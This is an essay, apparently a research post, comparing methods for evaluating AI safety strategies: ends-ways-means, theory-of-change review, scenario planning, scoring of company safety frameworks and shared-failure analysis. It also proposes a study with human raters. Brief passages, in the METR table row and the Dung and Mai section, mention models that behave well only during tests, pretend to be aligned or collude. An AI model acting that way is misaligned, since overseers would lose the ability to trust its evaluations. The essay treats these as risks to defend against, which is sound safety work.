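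The framework's defenders mostly concede that it leaves out the opponent. Whitt agrees that any strategy without an opponent is deficient, but says that using ends-ways-means doesn't prevent anyone from considering the adversary as well. Milevski's 2012 paper, *Whence derives predictability in strategy*, proposes judging a strategy's ways against the opponent's. Both repairs are sensible, but they depend on knowledge that the user has to bring from elsewhere. The framework is therefore still inadequate as a theory of strategy, because it doesn't explain the opponent, which is the main subject of such a theory.

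### Formulas, endings and the record

ML Cavanaugh's essay for the Modern War Institute opens with him showing a draft strategy to a senior officer, who wanted a clearer ends-ways-means analysis. Cavanaugh "grudgingly included the formula". He argues that the framework neglects the adversary, that it is too formulaic, that "ends" don't really end, and that American strategy has been unremarkable since the military adopted it.

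Defenders usually answer the first of these three criticisms by saying that Lykke never meant anyone to calculate. Elkus, although a critic, notes that Lykke presented the elements as questions to ask, not variables to plug in. He blames American military culture for making them look scientific. Milevski also thinks most of the criticism applies to the people who use the model. Lykke assumed that his students had served in the field and knew the limits of any scheme.

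That defence works for Lykke, but the framework can still mislead people who lack the experience he assumed. A donor who has never worked in a legislature or an AI company may put too much confidence in a neatly completed table. The framework is also easy to misuse in hindsight. Elkus complains of "just-so" stories in which every failed general turns out to have balanced ends, ways and means badly, and people could explain the closure of every AI safety team in the same way.

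Elkus uses a classification by the military educator Christopher Paparone to show where such reasoning works. It suits problems that people can solve by calculation or by ruling out alternatives. It works less well when people disagree about what the problem is, which calls for negotiation, and worst when nobody understands cause and effect, which calls for "good enough" solutions and constant rethinking. Estimating the cost of monitoring equipment for data centres is the first kind of problem. Reaching an agreement between the United States and China is the second. Preparing for a superintelligence is the third, because nobody yet understands how one would behave. A single AI safety plan can contain all three kinds, so the framework is more reliable for some rows of the table than for others.

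King gives a good example of Cavanaugh's point about endings. An army can hand out tents to people who have lost their homes and stop when everyone has shelter. But the end in Iraq that President Bush celebrated with his "Mission Accomplished" appearance in May 2003 turned out to be the start of a longer war. King thinks a strategic end should be something a government can keep pursuing, such as a satisfactory relationship with Iraq.

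Most final ends in AI safety are of this lasting kind. To avoid extinction, for example, a treaty to halt AI development has to stay in force after it is signed. If a halt has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it has about a 55% chance of lasting 30 years. If the yearly risk is 5%, that chance falls to about 21%. An organisation that treats the signature as its end would leave this risk out. Cavanaugh's objection applies mainly to carelessly stated ends, because a reader can write "keep the halt in force" in the "ends" column and ask who will pay the inspectors in year 25.

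Meiser's weakest point is about the formula's record. He lists disappointments from Somalia to Afghanistan but concedes that correlation is not causation. Whitt answers that domestic politics, relations between soldiers and politicians, and the difficulty of strategy could all explain these disappointments. Nobody has compared strategists who used the formula with similar strategists who didn't, and no such evidence supports Meiser's own method either.

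King would replace much of the framework with problem-driven iterative adaptation, a cycle from business and international development in which people try several responses to a problem, learn quickly from the results and expand what works. He says the Allies developed their successful tactics of 1918 in roughly this way, after four years and millions of deaths. The method would work well for improving the monitoring of AI agents, where small failures are frequent and survivable, but it is a bad way to learn whether a superintelligence is aligned.

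### What the critics would keep

Most of these critics still find uses for ends-ways-means. Cavanaugh would keep it for checking means, and King recommends it for budgets and tactical planning. A teacher of strategy, also writing for the Modern War Institute, used to spend most class time on gaps between ends and means. The teacher now puts diagnosis and a theory of success first, but still thinks the older exercise is valuable. Dropping the framework also has risks. Mezzell and Hutto (2021), in *JDN 2-19*, compared recent American doctrine notes and warned that changes in how they present strategy could put organisational habit ahead of integrating means and ends.

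King also says the framework works best for understanding an adversary's strategy, because it shows what the adversary wants and which resources it can't do without. An outsider reading an AI safety plan is doing something similar. The critics have a much stronger case against using ends-ways-means to create a strategy than against using it to examine an existing one.

The ends-ways-means framework needs some additions when used as a checklist. The strategist Colin Gray, whom Milevski quotes, added assumptions to the three terms and praised the result for its simplicity. A reader of AI safety strategies should also record who or what would respond to each plan.

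| Plan | Who or what responds | Response that would hurt the plan | What the plan offers against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day waiting period | Rival developers | They keep working and catch up | A call for a longer period that binds everyone |
| MIRI's halt | Governments; better algorithms | Secret training; dangerous AI that needs fewer chips | Inspections; a ban on some research |
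| The AI Futures Project's Plan A | A government that wants to leave the deal | It races ahead with the chips it has built up | Each country can disable the other's new chips |
| METR's evaluations | Developers; the models under test | Less access; good behaviour only during tests | Publishing the terms of access; reading the models' reasoning |

Even this table covers only one move, and the other side will respond again. Elkus recommends games and computer simulations for studying what happens next, because players discover reactions nobody had listed beforehand. In the AI Futures Project's war games, agreements to shut AI down usually came too late, and a list of each side's ends, ways and means would not have shown the delay.

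## Does the framework find gaps that other methods miss?

Reviewers have several other ways to judge a strategy on paper. Donors go through charities' theories of change step by step, and AI safety groups use theories of victory and scenario planning. Richard Rumelt, a professor of business strategy, set out a popular method in *Good Strategy, Bad Strategy* (2011). *Evaluating Strategies* (Miller, 2020) proposes six criteria for national security strategies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the safety policies of 12 AI companies against a checklist. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) looks for conditions that would defeat several alignment techniques at once.

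| Method | What the reviewer starts with | What the reviewer asks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends-ways-means | A strategy and its resources | Would the ways achieve the ends, are the means enough, and are the costs tolerable? | Mechanism gaps, resource gaps, costs |
| Theory-of-change review | A causal chain from activities to impact | Why would each step cause the next, and who acts? | Weak steps and things to measure |
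| Theory of victory | A safe end state and a route to it | Would it last, and could anyone get there? | Missing or temporary end states |
| Rumelt's method | A diagnosis, a policy and some actions | What is the obstacle, and do the actions work together against it? | Goals without a strategy; conflicting actions |
| Scenario planning | A strategy and several possible futures | In which futures would it work? | Assumptions the strategy depends on |
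| Miller's criteria | A strategy and its surroundings | 19 questions under six headings | Strengths and weaknesses under each heading |
| Scoring of safety policies | A company's published policy | Does it contain each practice on a list? | Percentages |
| Shared-failure analysis | A set of safeguards | What would defeat several of them together? | Backups that are not really backups |

### Working along the causal chain

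Charity Entrepreneurship wants reviewers to ask, at every step of a theory of change, whether it is clear why A would cause B, how the step might fail, and what justifies any confidence in it. The best documents make these questions easy to answer by stating the evidence or assumption behind each step, marking the weakest steps, and naming who acts.

A reviewer can find mechanism gaps by naming the actor in each step of a plan, which doesn't require Lykke's three terms. Changing "Children are brought to immunisation camps" to "Parents bring their children" prompts the reviewer to wonder why a parent might stay at home. Similarly, if "dangerous models stay unreleased" in an AI safety plan becomes "the chief executive decides not to release a dangerous model", the obvious next question is why the chief executive would do that.

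The quality of the review depends on whether the last box in the chain is the charity's actual goal. Charity Entrepreneurship lists stopping too early as a common mistake. For example, a charity that wants to reduce disease but aims for more immunisations may choose an area with good clinics over one with a lot of disease.

### Starting from the future

A theory of victory works in the opposite direction. It describes a lasting safe end state and a plausible strategy for reaching it, and the reviewer checks whether a given plan leads there. Convergence Analysis, which researches AI strategy, suggests that a theory of victory should be plausible, actionable and sustainable.

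Sustainability is the most demanding of these. A 1% risk of catastrophe each year adds up to about 63% over 100 years. If the risk starts at 1% but falls by a tenth every year, the total never reaches 10%. So a plan that merely holds the risk at a low level doesn't qualify as sustainable, although it could give people time to find one that does.

BlueDot break the route into milestones, which makes it easier to see how far a plan would get. In their version, people first learn how to control very powerful AI, and developers then deploy only AI they can control. Whoever deploys it must not use it to dominate everyone else, and most people must keep some real power as machines take over their work. Finally, people use the resulting wealth to deal with problems such as poverty and disease. An alignment technique could achieve the first milestone without helping with the other four.

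This is a harsh test for specialists such as METR, whose work can only be one part of somebody else's route.

Neither AI experts nor professional forecasters predict AI well, so scenario planners don't try to describe a single future. They choose a few uncertain features of the world, combine them into scenarios and check how the strategy would perform in each. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* uses one such feature, the difficulty of alignment. If alignment is easy, Anthropic expects its techniques to produce beneficial systems. If alignment is impossible, the failure of those techniques would be evidence that Anthropic could show to everyone else.

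Looking at features in combination matters because they interact. Fast progress in AI might be welcome if alignment is easy and disastrous if it is hard. But the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. According to Convergence Analysis, one study of EU competition law had 486 possible scenarios, and another study, with 14 features, had more than 15 million. The second study used expert forecasts to cut these to four, which brings back the reliance on forecasting that scenario planning is supposed to avoid.

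Someone using the ends-ways-means framework usually tests a plan only against the future its author had in mind. They could repeat the tests for other futures, but the framework has no step for this.

### Diagnosis, conflict and sudden success

Rumelt's method has three parts: a diagnosis that explains the obstacle, a guiding policy that sets an overall approach to it and rules out some actions, and coherent actions that carry out the policy and reinforce each other. In one of his examples, a corner grocer is losing trade to a cheap supermarket that never closes. She could change hundreds of things, but once she decides to serve professionals who are too busy to cook, she knows to sell good prepared meals and open a second till for the early evening.

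Two of Rumelt's three parts go beyond ends-ways-means. The diagnosis serves the same purpose as Meiser's theory of the challenge. The requirement for coherent actions exposes ways that undermine each other, which a reader may miss when checking each way only against its own end. The three parts don't include resources, but Miller quotes a separate set of Rumelt's tests, which require that a strategy not overtax available resources.

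Miller, who taught strategy for more than five years at a military school for planners, wants strategies to be balanced, aware, candid, parsimonious, elegant and creative. "Balanced" mostly means that ends, ways and means match, so the first of his six criteria contains the whole ends-ways-means framework. He thinks this balance is necessary but not enough for success. The other five criteria cover how other actors will respond, the risks, the number of assumptions, whether people can understand and carry out the strategy, and whether it can adapt.

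His most unusual question is whether the strategy allows for dramatic success. The Soviet Union collapsed so quickly after the fall of the Berlin Wall that nobody had a plan for it. A group campaigning for an AI treaty could ask what it would do if the United States and China agreed to one next month, before inspectors had any equipment.

I am less convinced by "creative", which for Miller includes being unexpected. Surprise helps in a war, but a government that wants rivals to trust its halt on AI development should be as predictable as possible. Miller says a strategy is more likely to succeed the more of his criteria it meets, but he does not test this. He bases the criteria on earlier writing and his own teaching.

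### Scoring company safety policies

Since a summit in Seoul in 2024, 12 AI companies have published policies, which the industry calls safety frameworks, on how they identify and control catastrophic risks. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management, scored these policies against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from established practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

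Each criterion receives a score from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard), and "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups.

| Group | Parts, with their weights within the group | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known risks 40%, unknown risks 20%, modelling how harm could happen 40% | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
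| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting a tolerable level of risk 35%, turning it into thresholds 65% | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards 50%, monitoring 50% | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Decisions 25%, advice and challenge 20%, audit 20%, oversight 20%, culture 10%, transparency 5% | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and NVIDIA (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). A company that copied the best existing policy on every criterion would score 54%, the "peer ceiling". That is three times the median of 18%, so companies could improve a lot without inventing new policies.

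A checklist can reveal omissions that an ends-ways-means reading would miss. On one checklist, no company scored above 10% for searching for unidentified kinds of risk. A reader who starts from a company's stated ends has no reason to notice this gap, because the company never said it was trying to find such risks. The checklist includes this item because it draws on research into other dangerous industries.

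The totals are less useful. One criterion, whether the company promises to pause development if it can't achieve the safeguards it needs, makes up 3.25% of the total (25% × 65% × 20%). Anthropic got half marks for it under its May 2025 policy, so losing all credit would lower its total by about 1.6 points. Stelling and colleagues have not scored Anthropic's 2026 policy, which no longer contains the central pledge to hold back training. Many people would consider that pledge the most important sentence in the document, but dropping it would hardly change the total. Stelling and colleagues publish their reasoning for all 780 individual scores, and those are a better guide than the ranking.

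The scores also cover only what companies promise. A company gets credit for having a threshold even if it sets the threshold too high, and it may ignore its own policy. For example, xAI promised to share evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. Rankings also depend heavily on the method. Meta narrowly beats Google DeepMind here, but Google DeepMind gets 20% and Meta 5% on another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, because it counts more than written commitments. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the policy of G42, which came third.

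The 65 criteria include little about resources. An earlier proposal, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), covers them in much more detail. Graders would mark a policy from A to F on seven criteria. They would check whether clear causal pathways lead from the policy to an acceptable level of risk, and whether the company commits enough time, funding and talent. They would also check whether the people who carry out the policy can get the resources they need and are protected from interference by, for instance, the product team.

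Those last two questions almost exactly describe the trouble OpenAI's Superalignment team had, although the rubric came out after the team closed. So a method designed for AI companies already covers both mechanism gaps and resource gaps. However, Alaga and colleagues illustrated it with invented grades and did not apply it to a real policy.

### Safeguards that fail together

Companies often argue that no single safeguard has to be perfect, because they have several. Dung and Mai explain that this depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together about once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same conditions, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so nine of them add no protection.

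Dung and Mai checked seven alignment techniques against seven general ways they could fail, including sudden jumps in capability, AI systems that pretend to be aligned, AI systems that collude, and good behaviour in training that carries over badly to new situations. Training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model, as the Superalignment team tried, share almost all of their weaknesses. All three are easy to add to current training methods.

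Other combinations look better, such as having AI systems debate each other before a human judge while also adjusting the concepts a model represents internally. These two techniques mostly fail in different conditions, though nobody knows yet whether they can work together in a leading model. Six of the seven techniques depend on alignment training carrying over well to new situations.

The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. They also leave out monitoring and safety tests, which might fail for different reasons. But it is worth asking whether safety techniques could fail for the same reasons, and ends-ways-means doesn't include that question. A company could list all three cheap techniques as ways to the same end, with enough researchers and computing power for each. Each row of the table would look fine, and having three techniques would look safer than having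 one, even if all three could fail together.

### Seven methods on one plan

Armstrong's plan to teach AI systems to extend human values to new situations is a good test because he explains it at length and an ends-ways-means analysis of it already exists. The table below adds six other methods. Scoring of safety policies doesn't apply, since Armstrong has no company yet. "Yes" means the method's standard questions lead directly to the gap, and "partly" means a careful reviewer might find it.

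| Gap in the plan | Ends-ways-means | Theory-of-change review | Theory of victory | Rumelt | Scenarios | Miller | Shared failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No figures for the resources needed | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| No way to give secret methods to other researchers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| No reason for other developers to follow | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
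| No lasting safe end state | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Divides a problem that supposedly can't be divided | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Partial success could be dangerous | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Unprepared for early success | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Several safeguards could give way together | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

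The fifth gap comes from comparing the diagnosis with the actions. In the first of his two posts, Armstrong argues that nobody can divide alignment into simpler problems, at least not without value generalisation. He spent years on methods that tried to, such as AI systems that only answer questions, and says they kind of work, but only for very limited tasks. In his second post, he divides value generalisation into three components and proposes to solve each one. He might reply that the components stay connected, because the AI goes through them repeatedly to improve its decision. But he also says that solving alignment means solving value generalisation, so he needs to explain why value generalisation can be divided if alignment can't.

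Scenario planning draws attention to the cases between success and failure. For example, the project might teach an AI to recognise an unfamiliar situation and pick out its important features, but not to make a good decision. That could make the system more capable without improving its values. Armstrong promises to make partial successes available to others if the approach fails, which in this scenario would spread the dangerous capability. His ethics board might prevent the release, but that would break the promise.

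Miller's question about dramatic success exposes a different problem. If the research worked within a year, Armstrong might want to hand it to a trustworthy body, but no suitable one may exist by then.

The last gap is in the safeguards against misuse of the results. One very large offer from another company could tempt the safety-minded staff and investors at the same time, and leave the ethics board owning ideas that former employees were developing elsewhere. Armstrong's pivot to immediate profit looks fairly strong in this analysis because it is the only safeguard that doesn't depend on people turning down money.

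Ends-ways-means did not find any gap that every other method missed. Five of the eight gaps have only one "yes", in each case for a method other than ends-ways-means. The resource gap comes closest, because the only other "yes" is for Miller, whose first criterion is the same framework.

This is more a demonstration than a test, because one reader filled in the whole table and already knew the ends-ways-means results. A different reader might have thought of the shared safeguards in an ordinary theory-of-change review.

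### Is comparing means the framework's own contribution?

The table suggests that the framework's distinct contribution is probably to make readers compare the means a plan needs with the means it has, while a good theory-of-change review already finds missing mechanisms.

The second half is well supported. Both methods revealed that Armstrong has no way to share his methods and that other developers have no reason to follow him. Naming the actor in each step would also have exposed the missing mechanism in the hypothetical audit charity's plan.

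The first half of that claim is too strong. Charity Entrepreneurship used a theory of change to find two shortages in its own training programme. It might run out of talented applicants, and a lack of funding for young charities limits how many it can usefully found. Business writers also compare a strategy with the available means. Miller quotes Seymour Tilles, who tests whether a strategy is appropriate to the available resources, and Steven Wheelwright, who asks how well it fits them. Alaga and colleagues do the same for AI companies.

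Charity Entrepreneurship also tell grant-makers to expect a cost-effectiveness analysis, which puts a price on the inputs but doesn't compare them with what the charity has. If a $2 million programme would save 500 lives, it costs $4,000 per life whether the charity has $2 million or $200,000. And some of the most important means in AI safety, such as legal authority over developers or access to their models, have no price.

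The framework's likely advantage in finding gaps is therefore only over the usual theory-of-change review. In that review, a reviewer may not ask about resources, because the standard template makes them easy to skip. With ends-ways-means, skipping them leaves a column blank. This advantage is small, and a reviewer could probably get most of it by adding "needed" and "available" columns to a theory of change.

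### A study that could decide the matter

There isn't enough evidence yet to tell whether the framework finds gaps that other methods miss. Miller found that few works on strategy cover evaluation, and that most of those assess past strategies or concern business. At SaferAI, one researcher scored each criterion first, and others then reviewed the scores until few disagreements remained. This makes the scores more consistent, but we can't tell from them how often the researchers would have agreed if they had worked separately.

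BlueDot come closest to a comparison, having tried several methods during more than 100 hours of work on AI safety strategy. When they listed risks and looked for ways to block each one, about five risks led to some 25 scenarios, 125 steps and potentially thousands of interventions, with a heavy bias towards small fixes. Working from milestones gave them a clearer direction. But only one team tried the methods, one after another, and it used them to make plans rather than evaluate them.

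None of these groups assigned people to methods at random. Someone may have done so for strategy frameworks in another field, such as business or military education, so a funder should search there before paying for a new study.

A new study could recruit 80 raters and assign them at random to four groups of 20:

1. Raters who simply list the gaps they notice.
2. Raters who do a theory-of-change review.
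3. Raters who do the same review with the two extra columns.
4. Raters who use ends-ways-means.

All of them would read the same 12 strategies, with equal training and two hours for each. That comes to 1,920 hours, or about one person's working year. Recruiting them may be harder than paying them. Alaga and colleagues consider more than 20 participants a good number for a survey of experts and doubt that a very large sample will often be possible, so junior researchers would have to do much of the rating. Language models could do a cheap trial run, but 20 copies of one model should not count as 20 raters because they would tend to miss the same gaps.

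The organisers need to know which gaps are real. For half of the documents, they could take a fairly complete plan and create known gaps in it, for example by deleting the paragraph that explains a mechanism or cutting the budget to half of what the work requires. Some raters in each group would read the altered plans, and others would read the originals to show how often each method leads people to report gaps that aren't there. A panel that doesn't know which method each rater used would sort the answers into a common list.

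Simple percentages are a misleading measure of agreement between raters because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two raters each report a mechanism gap in 80% of strategies. They would agree 68% of the time by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree 76% of the time, Cohen's kappa, the usual statistic, is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Raters can also agree because their method leads them all to miss the same gaps, so agreement is only meaningful when considered together with accuracy.

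If the groups of raters are small, luck alone would lead each method to find some gaps that the other misses. Suppose each rater has a 30% chance of noticing a certain gap, whatever the method. A group of five misses it 17% of the time, so there is a 14% chance that the first group finds it and the second doesn't. With 40 such gaps, each of two equally good methods would find, on average, five or six that the other missed. With groups of 20, each group would almost certainly find all 40.

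**Later outcomes.** A strategy's success is a poor measure of its quality. Miller notes that people praise the American policy of containing the Soviet Union because it seemed to work, though another policy might have ended the Cold War sooner or with fewer deaths. Testing individual steps is better. For instance, raters could estimate the chance that outside researchers will be using Armstrong's methods by the end of 2028. Each estimate's penalty would be the square of its difference from the outcome, which counts as 1 if they are and 0 if they aren't. If nobody is using them, a rater who said 20% would get a penalty of 0.04 and one who said 80% would get 0.64.

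Publishing a warning can undermine this check, because the warning will look wrong if the organisation fixes the problem. The organisers could keep the findings secret for two years, but it would be hard to defend hiding a serious flaw from a company that is about to train a dangerous model. The damaged documents avoid this problem and give results within weeks, so they should be the main evidence.

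The comparison between the third and fourth groups is the most informative. If both find the missing resources equally often, and more often than the second group, then the two extra columns account for the improvement and reviewers don't need Lykke's terms. If the fourth group finds them more often than the third, the terms are worth teaching. If the first group does as well as all the others, donors should spend less on methods and more on reading time for good reviewers.
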